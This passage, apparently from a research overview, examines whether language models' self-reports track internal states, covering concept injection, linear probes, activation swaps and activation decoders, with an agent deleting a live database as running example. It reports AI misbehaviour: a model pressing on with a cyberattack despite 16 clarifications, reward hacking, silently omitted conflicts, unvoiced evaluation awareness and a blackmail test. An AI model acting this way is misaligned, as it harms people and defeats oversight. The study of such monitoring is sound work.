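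Finally, the model's reasoning may favour whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. This would explain the invalid arguments and the drift, but it does not easily explain the response to one clarification, which stated that nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not lead to the data that the model was trying to retrieve. That gave a model aiming only to finish a reason to stop, but with all 16 clarifications Mythos 5 never did. It may have discounted the statement, or continued out of something like momentum. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) also reports AISI's caution that the reasoning may have caused the behaviour or only justified a strategy that the model was already pursuing.

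These explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different models. For Mythos 5, the evidence favours some combination of two: that the situation looks different to the model while it is doing the task, and that its reasoning protects its current plan. Three changes to the experiment would help to tell the explanations apart.

| Change | Possible result | What it would support |
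|---|---|---|
| Let the questioned copies go back to the task | Copies that answered "real" stop more often than copies that answered "simulated" | The model represents the situation differently when it works |
| | Both kinds carry on equally often | The fact doesn't guide action, or the answer is a learned response |
| Make the maintainer part of the exercise | The model still says that an attack would harm a real person | The answer is a learned response |
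| Set a harmless task that only a real person's help can complete | Invalid arguments now favour "real" | The reasoning bends towards finishing |

In the first experiment, every copy should get the same question. If all the questioned copies stopped, whatever they answered, the question might have sounded to them like an objection. The comparison also needs a level of evidence at which the copies give different answers, such as about four clarifications for Mythos 5.

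If both kinds of copy carried on, their behaviour alone would not show whether the model had represented the maintainer as real while it worked. To find out, an investigator would have to apply Harding's tests of information and use to the working copy's activations while that copy chose its next step.

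## Testing whether the report depends on the internal state

Harding's test of use is to change an internal state and check whether the output changes as expected. Researchers have applied the same idea to self-reports by putting a known state into a model, leaving the text unchanged and asking the model about that state. If the report changes to match, the model can't have worked it out from the text alone or just repeated what AI assistants usually say about themselves.

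### Planting a concept and asking about it

Concept injection adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model. To inject "bread", a researcher

1. gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it replies;
2. does the same with many other words and subtracts their average, which leaves a pattern v that is roughly specific to bread;
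3. explains in a new conversation that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and asks whether it detects one;
4. changes the activations h at that layer to h + αv while the model reads the question and writes its reply, where α sets the strength;
5. runs the same conversation without adding anything, and compares the replies.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried this on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria, of which the first two resemble Comșa and Shanahan's test:

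- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the network. A model that infers its state by reading its own earlier replies does not qualify.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has registered that it is in the state, and does not just translate the state into words.

The last criterion addresses reports that are accurate and grounded even though the model recognised nothing before making them. For example, someone might ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it in a way that makes it likely to write "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the next word. Asking whether the model detects an injected thought makes this less likely, because an injected pattern for, say, bread does not by itself supply the word "yes". Lindsey therefore counted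 a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before it mentioned the concept. He regards this as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, since he did not look for one inside the network.

Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so the true rate of false alarms is probably below about 4%. A "yes" is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is very weak evidence that there wasn't one. If a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials, and a model detects a fifth of the injections with no false alarms, there is still a 44% chance that the researcher injected something when the model says "no".

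An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the models did not say yes more often. Injecting a pattern for bread might also make a model more likely to talk about bread, and it could do so by claiming to detect a thought about bread. To test this, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way. Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

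The result depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested the model had recognised what was happening.

In another experiment, which is more relevant to questions about an earlier step in a task, Lindsey replaced the model's reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The models usually called it an accident. When he added the pattern for bread to the activations from before the reply, Opus 4 and 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the models' answers depended partly on their activations before the word appeared. However,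 the invented reasons show that much of such an answer may still be made up.

### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

Lindsey's measure of success combined noticing an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured them separately. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the untouched trials, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

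The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even with "apple" excluded, both models' wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant words than the injected ones.

Two further experiments affected Qwen's ability to name the injected concept more than its ability to detect the injection. In the introduction to the test, the model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". When Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the concept they were about to inject, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.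 In another experiment, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that a model names bread correctly because the injected pattern makes it talk about bread, as it would in any conversation. This seems right for most of their data, and it weakens the evidence from correct naming in Lindsey's experiment, where the injection continued during the reply. But when they injected at layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection early did not significantly reduce mentions of the concept. Some information about the concept must have remained in the stored activations, whether or not the model used it to detect anything.

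An injection could also make Qwen agree to things that were plainly false. In 29% of its coherent replies at one setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. The evidence for detection therefore comes from the layers where Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed to any of these falsehoods. The researchers interpreted the question about another model differently in an earlier version of the paper, and they describe the whole paradigm as very sensitive to the prompt.

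Models may also detect an injection but answer that there was none. An investigator can estimate the answer a model would give from an intermediate layer by converting that layer's activations directly into probabilities for the next word. Lederman and Mahowald did this for trials in which the models coherently denied any injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times those in runs without an injection. Later layers suppressed the difference. Injection lowered these odds on ordinary questions whose correct answer was "no", so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the rise.

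Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Latent Introspection* that a model's activations can show that it has detected an earlier injection even when it generates text denying this. They also found that the stored activations still distinguished the injected concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection can leave traces, and make a concept more probable, without the model recognising that anything has happened to it.

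The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to affect how readily a model reports what it detects. Macar and colleagues (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to a circuit spread across the network that responds to anomalies. They also trained a single vector that improved the model's reports of injections by about 75% on new concepts while leaving the underlying computation largely intact. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, take this as evidence that reports depend heavily on a threshold that later training has shaped. Lindsey's comparisons also support this. Models trained only on text prediction raised so many false alarms that none did better than chance, and some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse requests. An agent may therefore deny having thought that a database was live because its developers trained it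 to be reluctant to make such claims about itself.

### Controls that change only the input

For a model, detecting an anomaly in its activations may not be very different from detecting one in a text. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues included a condition they call gaslighting, in which they left the activations alone and added sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about apple" to the prompt. In one version of the test, the model could answer only that the researcher had injected a thought or had done nothing. In the other, it could also answer that the researcher had manipulated the prompt.

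With two answer options, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B behaved much as Claude had, raising few false alarms and detecting a fair share of injections. But they also reported injections in trials where only the text had changed. With three options, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama was close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen 2.5 72B hardly ever reported anything in either version of the test.

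Singh and colleagues also re-examined neurofeedback experiments, which are named after a technique that shows people readings of their own brain activity. In the original version, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) chose a direction in a model's activations and labelled sentences by whether they scored high or low on it. They then showed the model labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Since the labels come from the model's own activations, success looks like self-monitoring.

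However, the direction often corresponds to something obvious in the sentence. One direction came from a classifier trained to recognise moral wrongs, such as telling a baby that you hate her. A model can label these sentences correctly by judging whether the act was wrong, without any information about its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the moral labels at random before training the classifier. The resulting direction was still a property of the activations but no longer corresponded to right and wrong. The accuracy of two Llama models fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

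For other directions, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the model's initial encoding of each word, before the network had processed the sentence, and it did about as well as the model. They found the same in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), where the labels reflected how strongly a model held to a fact it had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a prompt named Rome instead. A classifier that saw only the encodings of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time for Llama 3 70B's own belief, compared with 46% for the model. For Gemma 3 27B the figures were 57% and 48%. Much of the information in the labels was therefore available from the names alone. The comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for the models, because the classifier had learned from 450 examples and the models had seen only 30.

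Singh and colleagues state the general requirement in terms of information. Let t be the text, h(t) the activations it produces and y the label that the model has to report. For a correct report to show privileged access,

I(t; y) should be low and I(h(t); y) should be high,

where I is the measure of shared information used earlier. An observer with only the text would then be unable to do the task.

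No neurofeedback task can meet this condition if it is taken literally. In a fixed model the text determines the activations, so the activations can't contain more information about the label than the text does (I(h(t); y) ≤ I(t; y)). The condition makes sense if it concerns what an observer can work out from the text without knowing the model's weights, which is how Singh and colleagues explain it in words.

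Concept injection meets even the literal condition. If the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to inject a concept, the text contains no information about the result, but the activations do contain it. A perfect detector's reports would provide 1 bit of information about each toss. Reports from the hypothetical model that notices a fifth of injections and raises no false alarms would provide about 0.11 bits per toss.

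Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough. A model that judges whether a film review is positive reads the answer from its activations, but nobody calls this introspection. Their strong definition requires a second-order process, meaning a computation whose input represents another computation in the same system. In people, researchers can distinguish such a process from the one that performs the task. Two people may be equally accurate at a task while one has a much better sense of when she is right, and disrupting parts of the prefrontal cortex can impair people's confidence judgments without reducing their accuracy. A model's answers can't show whether it has a second-order process, because an ordinary computation could have produced the same answers. Showing that it has one would require intervening inside the network, for instance by disrupting the reports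 without changing the behaviour they describe.

### What the controls leave standing

This argument is convincing against the claim that models have a dedicated inner monitor, but much weaker against the claim that a report can depend on an internal state. An anomaly detector that reads activations still provides information about them. Singh and colleagues accept that success with two options demonstrates privileged access by definition, since nothing in the text distinguishes the trials.

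The test with three options also requires a model to identify the cause of a state, not just the state itself. Someone can know that she is hungry without knowing whether the cause is a missed lunch or a drug. Similarly, a model might register that apples are unusually prominent in its processing without being able to tell whether the cause is a prompt or a researcher's intervention. Singh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some prompts will probably produce nearly the same activations as an injection, in which case no model could always tell them apart.

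The layer at which they injected the concepts may also matter. The best results for Llama 3.1 70B came from layer 2 of 80, very close to the input, whereas Lindsey's best layer was two-thirds of the way through. A change that early may be hard to distinguish from a change in the text. They also tried later layers, which gave no better results, so this can't be the whole explanation. But in one of Lindsey's experiments, he injected a concept while models read a sentence. All the models did well above chance at copying out the sentence and, when asked instead for the word they were thinking about, naming the concept. They had not confused the injected concept with the text, although nobody asked them to classify one against the other.

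The relabelled control has a similar limit. The model's failure on a random direction rules out general access to its activations, but it might still have access to the states that it has some use for, just as people can report hunger but not the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons. And as with Nisbett and Wilson's observers, a classifier that matches the model doesn't prove that the model relied on the text. The burden of proof is still on those who claim self-monitoring, and the neurofeedback results aren't enough to meet it.

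### Ratings that follow the state after the question

Injected concepts are artificial, so a more useful test would be whether reports track states that arise in ordinary conversation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked small models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, from 0 to 9, after each turn of a ten-turn conversation. They compared each rating with an internal measure of the same state. For happiness, the measure was how far the model's activations lay along a direction that separates replies written under instructions to be happy from those written under instructions to be sad.

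The models gave nearly the same digit every time, so Martorell and Bianchi used the probabilities behind it. If P(i) is the probability that the model answers with the digit i, the rating is

E = Σ i · P(i), summed over the digits 0 to 9.

A model that assigns a 70% probability to 5 and 30% to 6 has an average rating of 5.3, although its most likely answer is 5.

The paper exists in two versions with different titles and nearly opposite conclusions. In the first, LLaMA 3.2 3B's ratings correlated well with the internal measure taken before the question, and Martorell and Bianchi concluded that small models can report their emotive states quantitatively. The later version, *Don't Ask*, concludes that the ratings are weak evidence about the state before the question.

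| State | First version: before the question | Later version: before the question | Later version: after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The figures from the first version are rank correlations for one model. Those from the later version, averaged over eight models, are the change in the rating, in standard deviations, when the internal measure rises by one standard deviation. They also exclude any trend that the rating and the measure share over the conversation.

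Removing shared trends can't explain the whole difference, because the first version also found correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 within the first turn alone. The later version used a different method of building the internal measures and new, more varied conversations, 100 per model instead of 40. One or both of these changes clearly contributed to the difference. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the measures of interest and focus rose during conversations in the first version and fell in the later one. An internal measure can change with the way researchers build it, so it is not a neutral standard for checking a report.

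The later version's most important finding is that asking the question changes the state. Asking for a rating moved the internal measure of wellbeing by 2.8 standard deviations and that of interest by 5.3, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued without the question. Asking how long the last reply was moved both measures almost exactly as far, so the question's emotional content did not cause the change. The ratings mostly followed the model's state after it had read the question. Where there was a significant positive relationship, the internal measure explained 13.6% of the variance in ratings when taken after the question and 2.0% when taken before it. These figures overstate the overall relationship because they leave out the combinations of model and state that showed no significant positive relationship, which were 13 of the 32 after the question and 19 before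 it.

In both versions, the ratings depended causally on the internal state. In the later one, changing a moderate push towards sadness to an equal push towards happiness raised the happiness rating by an average of 2.1 points out of 9. The reports therefore pass a test of grounding but give almost no information about the state the investigator wanted to measure. Similarly, if adding a pattern changed the answer of an agent in the middle of a task, that would not show whether the agent had been in that state when it wrote the delete command.

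### Whether a decision and a report share computation

One way round this problem is to compare the computation behind a decision with the computation behind a report about it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did so with preferences that they had trained into a model themselves. They invented tastes for 100 fictitious or borrowed characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each taste consisted of five random weights, one for each attribute, such as price or noise. The value of an option x was

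U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where pᵢ is the weight for attribute i and the fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. The model learned only from pairs of options and the character's choice between them. Nobody told it the weights, and because the weights were random, common sense couldn't supply them.

Atkinson and colleagues then used the model's choices to infer the weights it was using, and asked it in separate conversations to state those weights. They call the model faithful to the extent that the stated weights match the inferred ones. Qwen3 32B learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices.

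| Point in training | Agreement between choices and the intended weights | Agreement between choices and stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The training never included questions about weights, so the improvement in self-reports was a by-product. It appeared only in the largest of the five Qwen3 models. The other four also learned to choose well, but the stated weights of the 4B and 8B models ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

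When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained weights from the large model layer by layer, performance responded five or six layers earlier in the network at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. An experiment on Qwen3 14B supports this. The model described its preferences badly when they trained all 40 layers, but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

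To test whether decisions and reports rely on the same parts of the network, the researchers added one new character at a time to each checkpoint by training a small set of extra weights. After filtering, they had 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in whether their self-reports were faithful. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the extra weights contributed to its decisions and how much to its reports. They calculated the similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

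These estimates are approximations, so Atkinson and colleagues also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same amount.

The measure can't yet confirm that an individual model's reports depend on its internal state. Scores among the faithful models had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a faithful model one standard deviation below the group's average would score 0.08, the same as the average unfaithful model. Such a model might be giving correct reports through a process unrelated to its decisions, or the measure might have missed the connection. In these pairs, every faithful model was built on the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the earlier, so some other effect of the extra training could have contributed to the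 difference in scores.

Still, this experiment comes closer than concept injection to what the engineer needs to know. It compares a report with a decision that the model makes for its own reasons in a separate conversation, and nobody has to know whether the report is true. Its main weakness is that the preferences were simple and artificial. Each was a sum of five weighted attributes, and an agent's view of a database may not take that form.

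### From planted concepts to situations

A planted concept is usually a single word. But an agent that understands its situation has to represent that the records belong to real customers, that the command will delete them and that nobody has approved this. Lindsey left open whether models can detect injected propositions like these. Lederman and Mahowald's results give little reason to hope that a model that notices something unusual about its processing could say what it is.

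A model can answer "Is this database live?" without introspection, that is, without representing any of its own states. For that question, the engineer needs to know whether the answer and the command draw on the same information, which is closer to what Atkinson and colleagues tested. Introspection becomes necessary when the engineer asks, "Did you think it was live when you wrote the command?" The most relevant evidence there is Lindsey's experiment with out-of-place words, in which models' answers depended partly on their earlier activations. But that experiment concerned an intention to say one word in the previous turn, whereas a delete command may come after hours of work.

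With access to the agent's activations, the engineer could adapt concept injection to the situation itself:

1. Collect pairs of transcripts that match except that the server holds live records in one and a test copy in the other. Stop each just before the delete command and average the differences in activations. Use servers with varied names, so that the pattern does not simply stand for "prod".
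2. Add this pattern to new runs on test copies. Ask some copies of the agent about the records and let others continue working.
3. Ask questions whose answers don't repeat the concept, such as "Would anyone lose anything if this command ran?" Otherwise the pattern may only make the word "live" more likely.
4. Repeat the runs with an unrelated pattern of the same size, and with a sentence in the transcript saying that the records are real.
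5. Remove the pattern from runs on live databases, and check again what the agent answers and what it does.

If adding the pattern changes the agent's answers but not its deletions, while adding the sentence changes both, then the agent can act on the fact but doesn't use this pattern to do so. If adding the pattern changes both and adding an unrelated pattern changes neither, the answers and the deletions can depend on a common state. Removing the pattern is the most important test, because an agent may respond to an added pattern that it never uses in ordinary work. If an agent working on a live database becomes more willing to delete records once the pattern is removed, and also stops saying that customers would lose data, it was probably relying on that state both to answer and to decide whether to delete.

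## Reading the situation from the model's activations

The engineer has to find the state that marks a database as live before they can remove it, and they can do so without asking the agent anything. A linear probe tests whether the agent's activations carry the information that the database is live, and swapping activations between two runs tests whether the agent uses that information. Activation decoders, which are models trained to describe activations in ordinary language, are more convenient but harder to trust.

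### Training and testing a linear probe

Suppose the engineer has 400 transcripts, half with live databases and half with test copies, and stops each one just before the delete command. They record the activation vector h at one layer. The probe turns it into a probability that the database is live:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Here w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by a weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for live databases and close to 0 for test copies.

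The vector h usually has several thousand entries. When there are more entries than transcripts, some choice of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the engineer assigned the labels by tossing a coin. High accuracy on the training transcripts is therefore very weak evidence that the probe works. The engineer needs to test it on new transcripts, preferably from servers that were not in the training transcripts, because the probe may rely on features specific to individual servers.

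A control task measures how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. The engineer gives every server a random label, uses that label for all of the server's transcripts, and trains a second probe on these labels. If the real probe labels 95% of new transcripts from servers in its training data correctly and the control probe labels 90% correctly, memorising could explain nearly all of the real probe's success. It could not explain nearly all of it if the control probe labelled only 55% correctly.

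The probe could still have learned to detect "prod" in the server's name, so the engineer should also test it on servers whose names conflict with their use.

### Information that the model does not use

A probe can be perfectly accurate about something that has no effect on what the model does. Suppose a network has only two activations. The first, h₁, is +1 if the agent's instructions call for a deletion and −1 if they don't. The second, h₂, is +1 for a live database and −1 for a test copy. The rest of the network issues the delete command whenever 3h₁ + 0·h₂ is above zero. A probe that reads h₂ will always identify live databases correctly, but changing h₂ will never change whether the network issues the command.

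Real networks carry a lot of unused information, because each layer adds its results to a running total instead of replacing what was there. Even information that a network does use can have less influence on the answer than other information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to use a calculating tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its activations contained a pattern for "ends in 92" at the tool's output and one for "ends in 91" from its own earlier calculation, and the earlier calculation had more influence on the answer. A probe for the tool's result would probably have worked well, but it would have wrongly predicted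 that the model would answer 492.

To find out what the model uses, an investigator has to change the state h. They could push h along the probe's direction w or erase that direction, but this may produce activations that the network never has in normal use. In an interchange intervention, the investigator runs the model on two inputs, copies the activations at one place from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. This mostly avoids the problem because the copied activations come from a normal run. A correct prediction is most convincing when neither run would have produced the output alone.

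### How a model tracks what two characters believe

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) made predictions of this kind about Llama 3 70B in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is "coffee", and the answer to the same question about Bob is "unknown".

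Prakash and colleagues hypothesised that the model gives each character, container and drink a marker for whether it came first or second. At the word "coffee", the model stores the markers for the second character, second container and second drink together. When the question is about Carla and the cup, the model uses their markers to find that place in the story and retrieves the marker for the second drink, which it then uses to retrieve the word "coffee". They call each retrieval a lookback.

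To test this, they used a second story in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with something else. The correct answer to the same question is now "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the end of the prompt from this run into the run with beer and coffee. If the activations held the word itself, the model should answer "tea". If the activations held only the marker for the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the beer and coffee story and answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories.

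When researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they copied activations from after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The model therefore seems to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56. Using similar swaps, the researchers found the markers for characters and containers at the words for those characters and containers in layers 20 to 34, and at the words for the drinks in layers 33 to 38.

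Other stories stated whether one character could observe the other. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which the character could not observe the other, and copied in activations from a version in which the character could. Copying the activations of the sentence about observing changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink, but only at layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations of the later words had this effect only after layer 31. Between these ranges, copying either set alone failed, but copying both worked. This would be expected if the sentence holds an address and the later words hold a pointer to it, since changing only one would leave the two mismatched.

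These results meet Harding's conditions unusually well. The markers carry information, the model uses them to answer, and a wrong marker produces the wrong answer the hypothesis predicts. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work that used linear probes to read characters' beliefs and altered them to change a model's performance, but that work did not show how the model got from the story to the answer.

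Whether the mechanism is about belief is less clear. When neither character sees the other, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The markers could be a general record of who did what to which object. The stories in which one character observes the other come closer to testing belief, but with only two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what the model retrieves. The prompt also stated the rules, including that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action.

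The interventions used only stories that the model had answered correctly, and the models were chosen because they were good at the task. Llama 3 70B was right 95% of the time without statements about observing and 92% with them. The analysis also covered Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 88% and 97%. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 72% and 31%, so a smaller model may well lack part of this mechanism.

The engineer could use the same design to compare an answer with an action. In one simulated transcript, orders-1 is a test copy, orders-2 is live, and the agent's instruction is to clear the test copy. In another, billing-1 is live and billing-2 is the test copy. Copying a marker for "second" from the billing run into the orders run should make the agent delete orders-2, the live server. If the same swap also makes the agent name orders-2 when asked which server is safe to clear, the answer and the command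 rely on the same marker.

### Error rates of probes for truth and cheating

Researchers train a probe for truth on statements that people have labelled true or false. In most collections, the true statements will also be more familiar, or more like what people usually write. A fair test therefore includes negations ("Paris is not the capital of Italy") and popular misconceptions. If the probe rates a popular misconception as true, it may be measuring what people tend to say, or the model may represent the misconception as true. Asking the model doesn't settle this, because its answer could repeat the misconception in either case.

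Transfer can also fail because the investigator sets the cut-off between yes and no in the wrong place. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that judged whether a model was being sycophantic. It nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. But ranking cases by how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" put a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time. This second figure, called the AUC, shows that the activations carried a usable signal, but an investigator would still need to work out which cut-off to use on new cases.

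The cut-off matters even more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe flags 90% of false statements and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. If one statement in a thousand is false, then out of 100,000 statements the probe will flag 90 of the 100 false ones and about 1,000 true ones. More than nine in ten of the statements it flags will therefore be true.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for detecting when a model exploits a faulty scoring scheme instead of doing its task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. But the signal does not necessarily mean that the model knows it is cheating. Models may cheat mostly when honest attempts have failed, and the probes could be detecting the failure. Comparing cheating with honest work after the same number of failed attempts would help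 to show whether the signal tracks cheating or failure.

### Decoders that describe activations in words

An investigator has to choose a probe's question in advance and collect labelled examples for it. A decoder can take a new question, or none. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The decoder's prompt contains the question and a placeholder for each activation vector v. At each placeholder, the decoder's own activation h becomes

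h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This gives every inserted vector the same length as the activation it joins, so the decoder receives the direction of v but not its strength.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the decoder had to answer questions about instructions the original model had received, such as what tone to adopt. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, it had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from.

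Karvonen and colleagues tested the decoders on information that was missing from the text. One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The decoder identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, they trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the decoder activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Decoders for the open models identified facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. Stored information can also be narrow, since models that answered over 80% of open questions about these people did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

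The training examples for these decoders needed known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this with natural language autoencoders, which consist of two language models. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z. The other, the reconstructor, has to recover h from z alone. Training reduces the average squared error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The score is the share of the variation in activations that survives the trip through words:

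1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both models started by learning from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation, which brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Invented details and echoes of the text

This training does not directly reward true descriptions. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer produced the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions contained false claims at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at neighbouring positions in the text. These findings cover only claims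 about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. The error rate for claims about what the model believes could be quite different.

A decoder can also answer correctly through *text inversion*, which means recovering the original text from the activations and then answering as any reader of that text would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a model given only the text matched or beat decoders on tests of extracting facts from activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion. It also reports that decoders gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently invented details when the investigators pressed for more.

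Text inversion is a serious problem for the engineer. The agent's activations may preserve the name orders-prod even if the agent never inferred that the database was live. A decoder could recover the name, infer from it that the database was live, and present that inference as the agent's. A question in the middle of a task raises the same problem, except that here the decoder makes the inference. A linear probe has much less capacity to do so, which is a good reason to prefer one when the question is known in advance.

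Bauer and colleagues tried to correct this fault through training. They had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. They then trained the decoder to answer these questions from the first half's activations. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the decoders still often invented details. Checking whether repeated answers agree helps filter these out. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Agreement doesn't rule out text inversion, because all ten answers could rest on the same inference from a server's name.

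### Looking for unspoken suspicion of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not express. They decoded the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the model counted as aware in more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, it never mentioned a test.

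For comparison, the researchers applied the measure to 50 transcripts of real coding work. It flagged 2, both conversations about designing evaluations, and they took this 4% as a rough noise level. With so few transcripts, the true level could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate slightly above 5% on an evaluation isn't clearly different from noise. The measure is also sensitive to rare mistakes. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would contain at least one such description.

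The decoder can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the decoder found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. The sample covered only 50 tokens of a long response, and even tokens next to the model's statement of suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it.

Two further experiments changed how likely the model should be to suspect a test. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations tried. Adding a pattern for "this is a test" to the activations raised the measure, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. These results are encouraging, but a decoder that only described the text would also find fewer signs of a test in a realistic prompt. And since the researchers added the pattern at every layer, including the one the decoder reads, the decoder could have reported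 the pattern even if the model suspected nothing.

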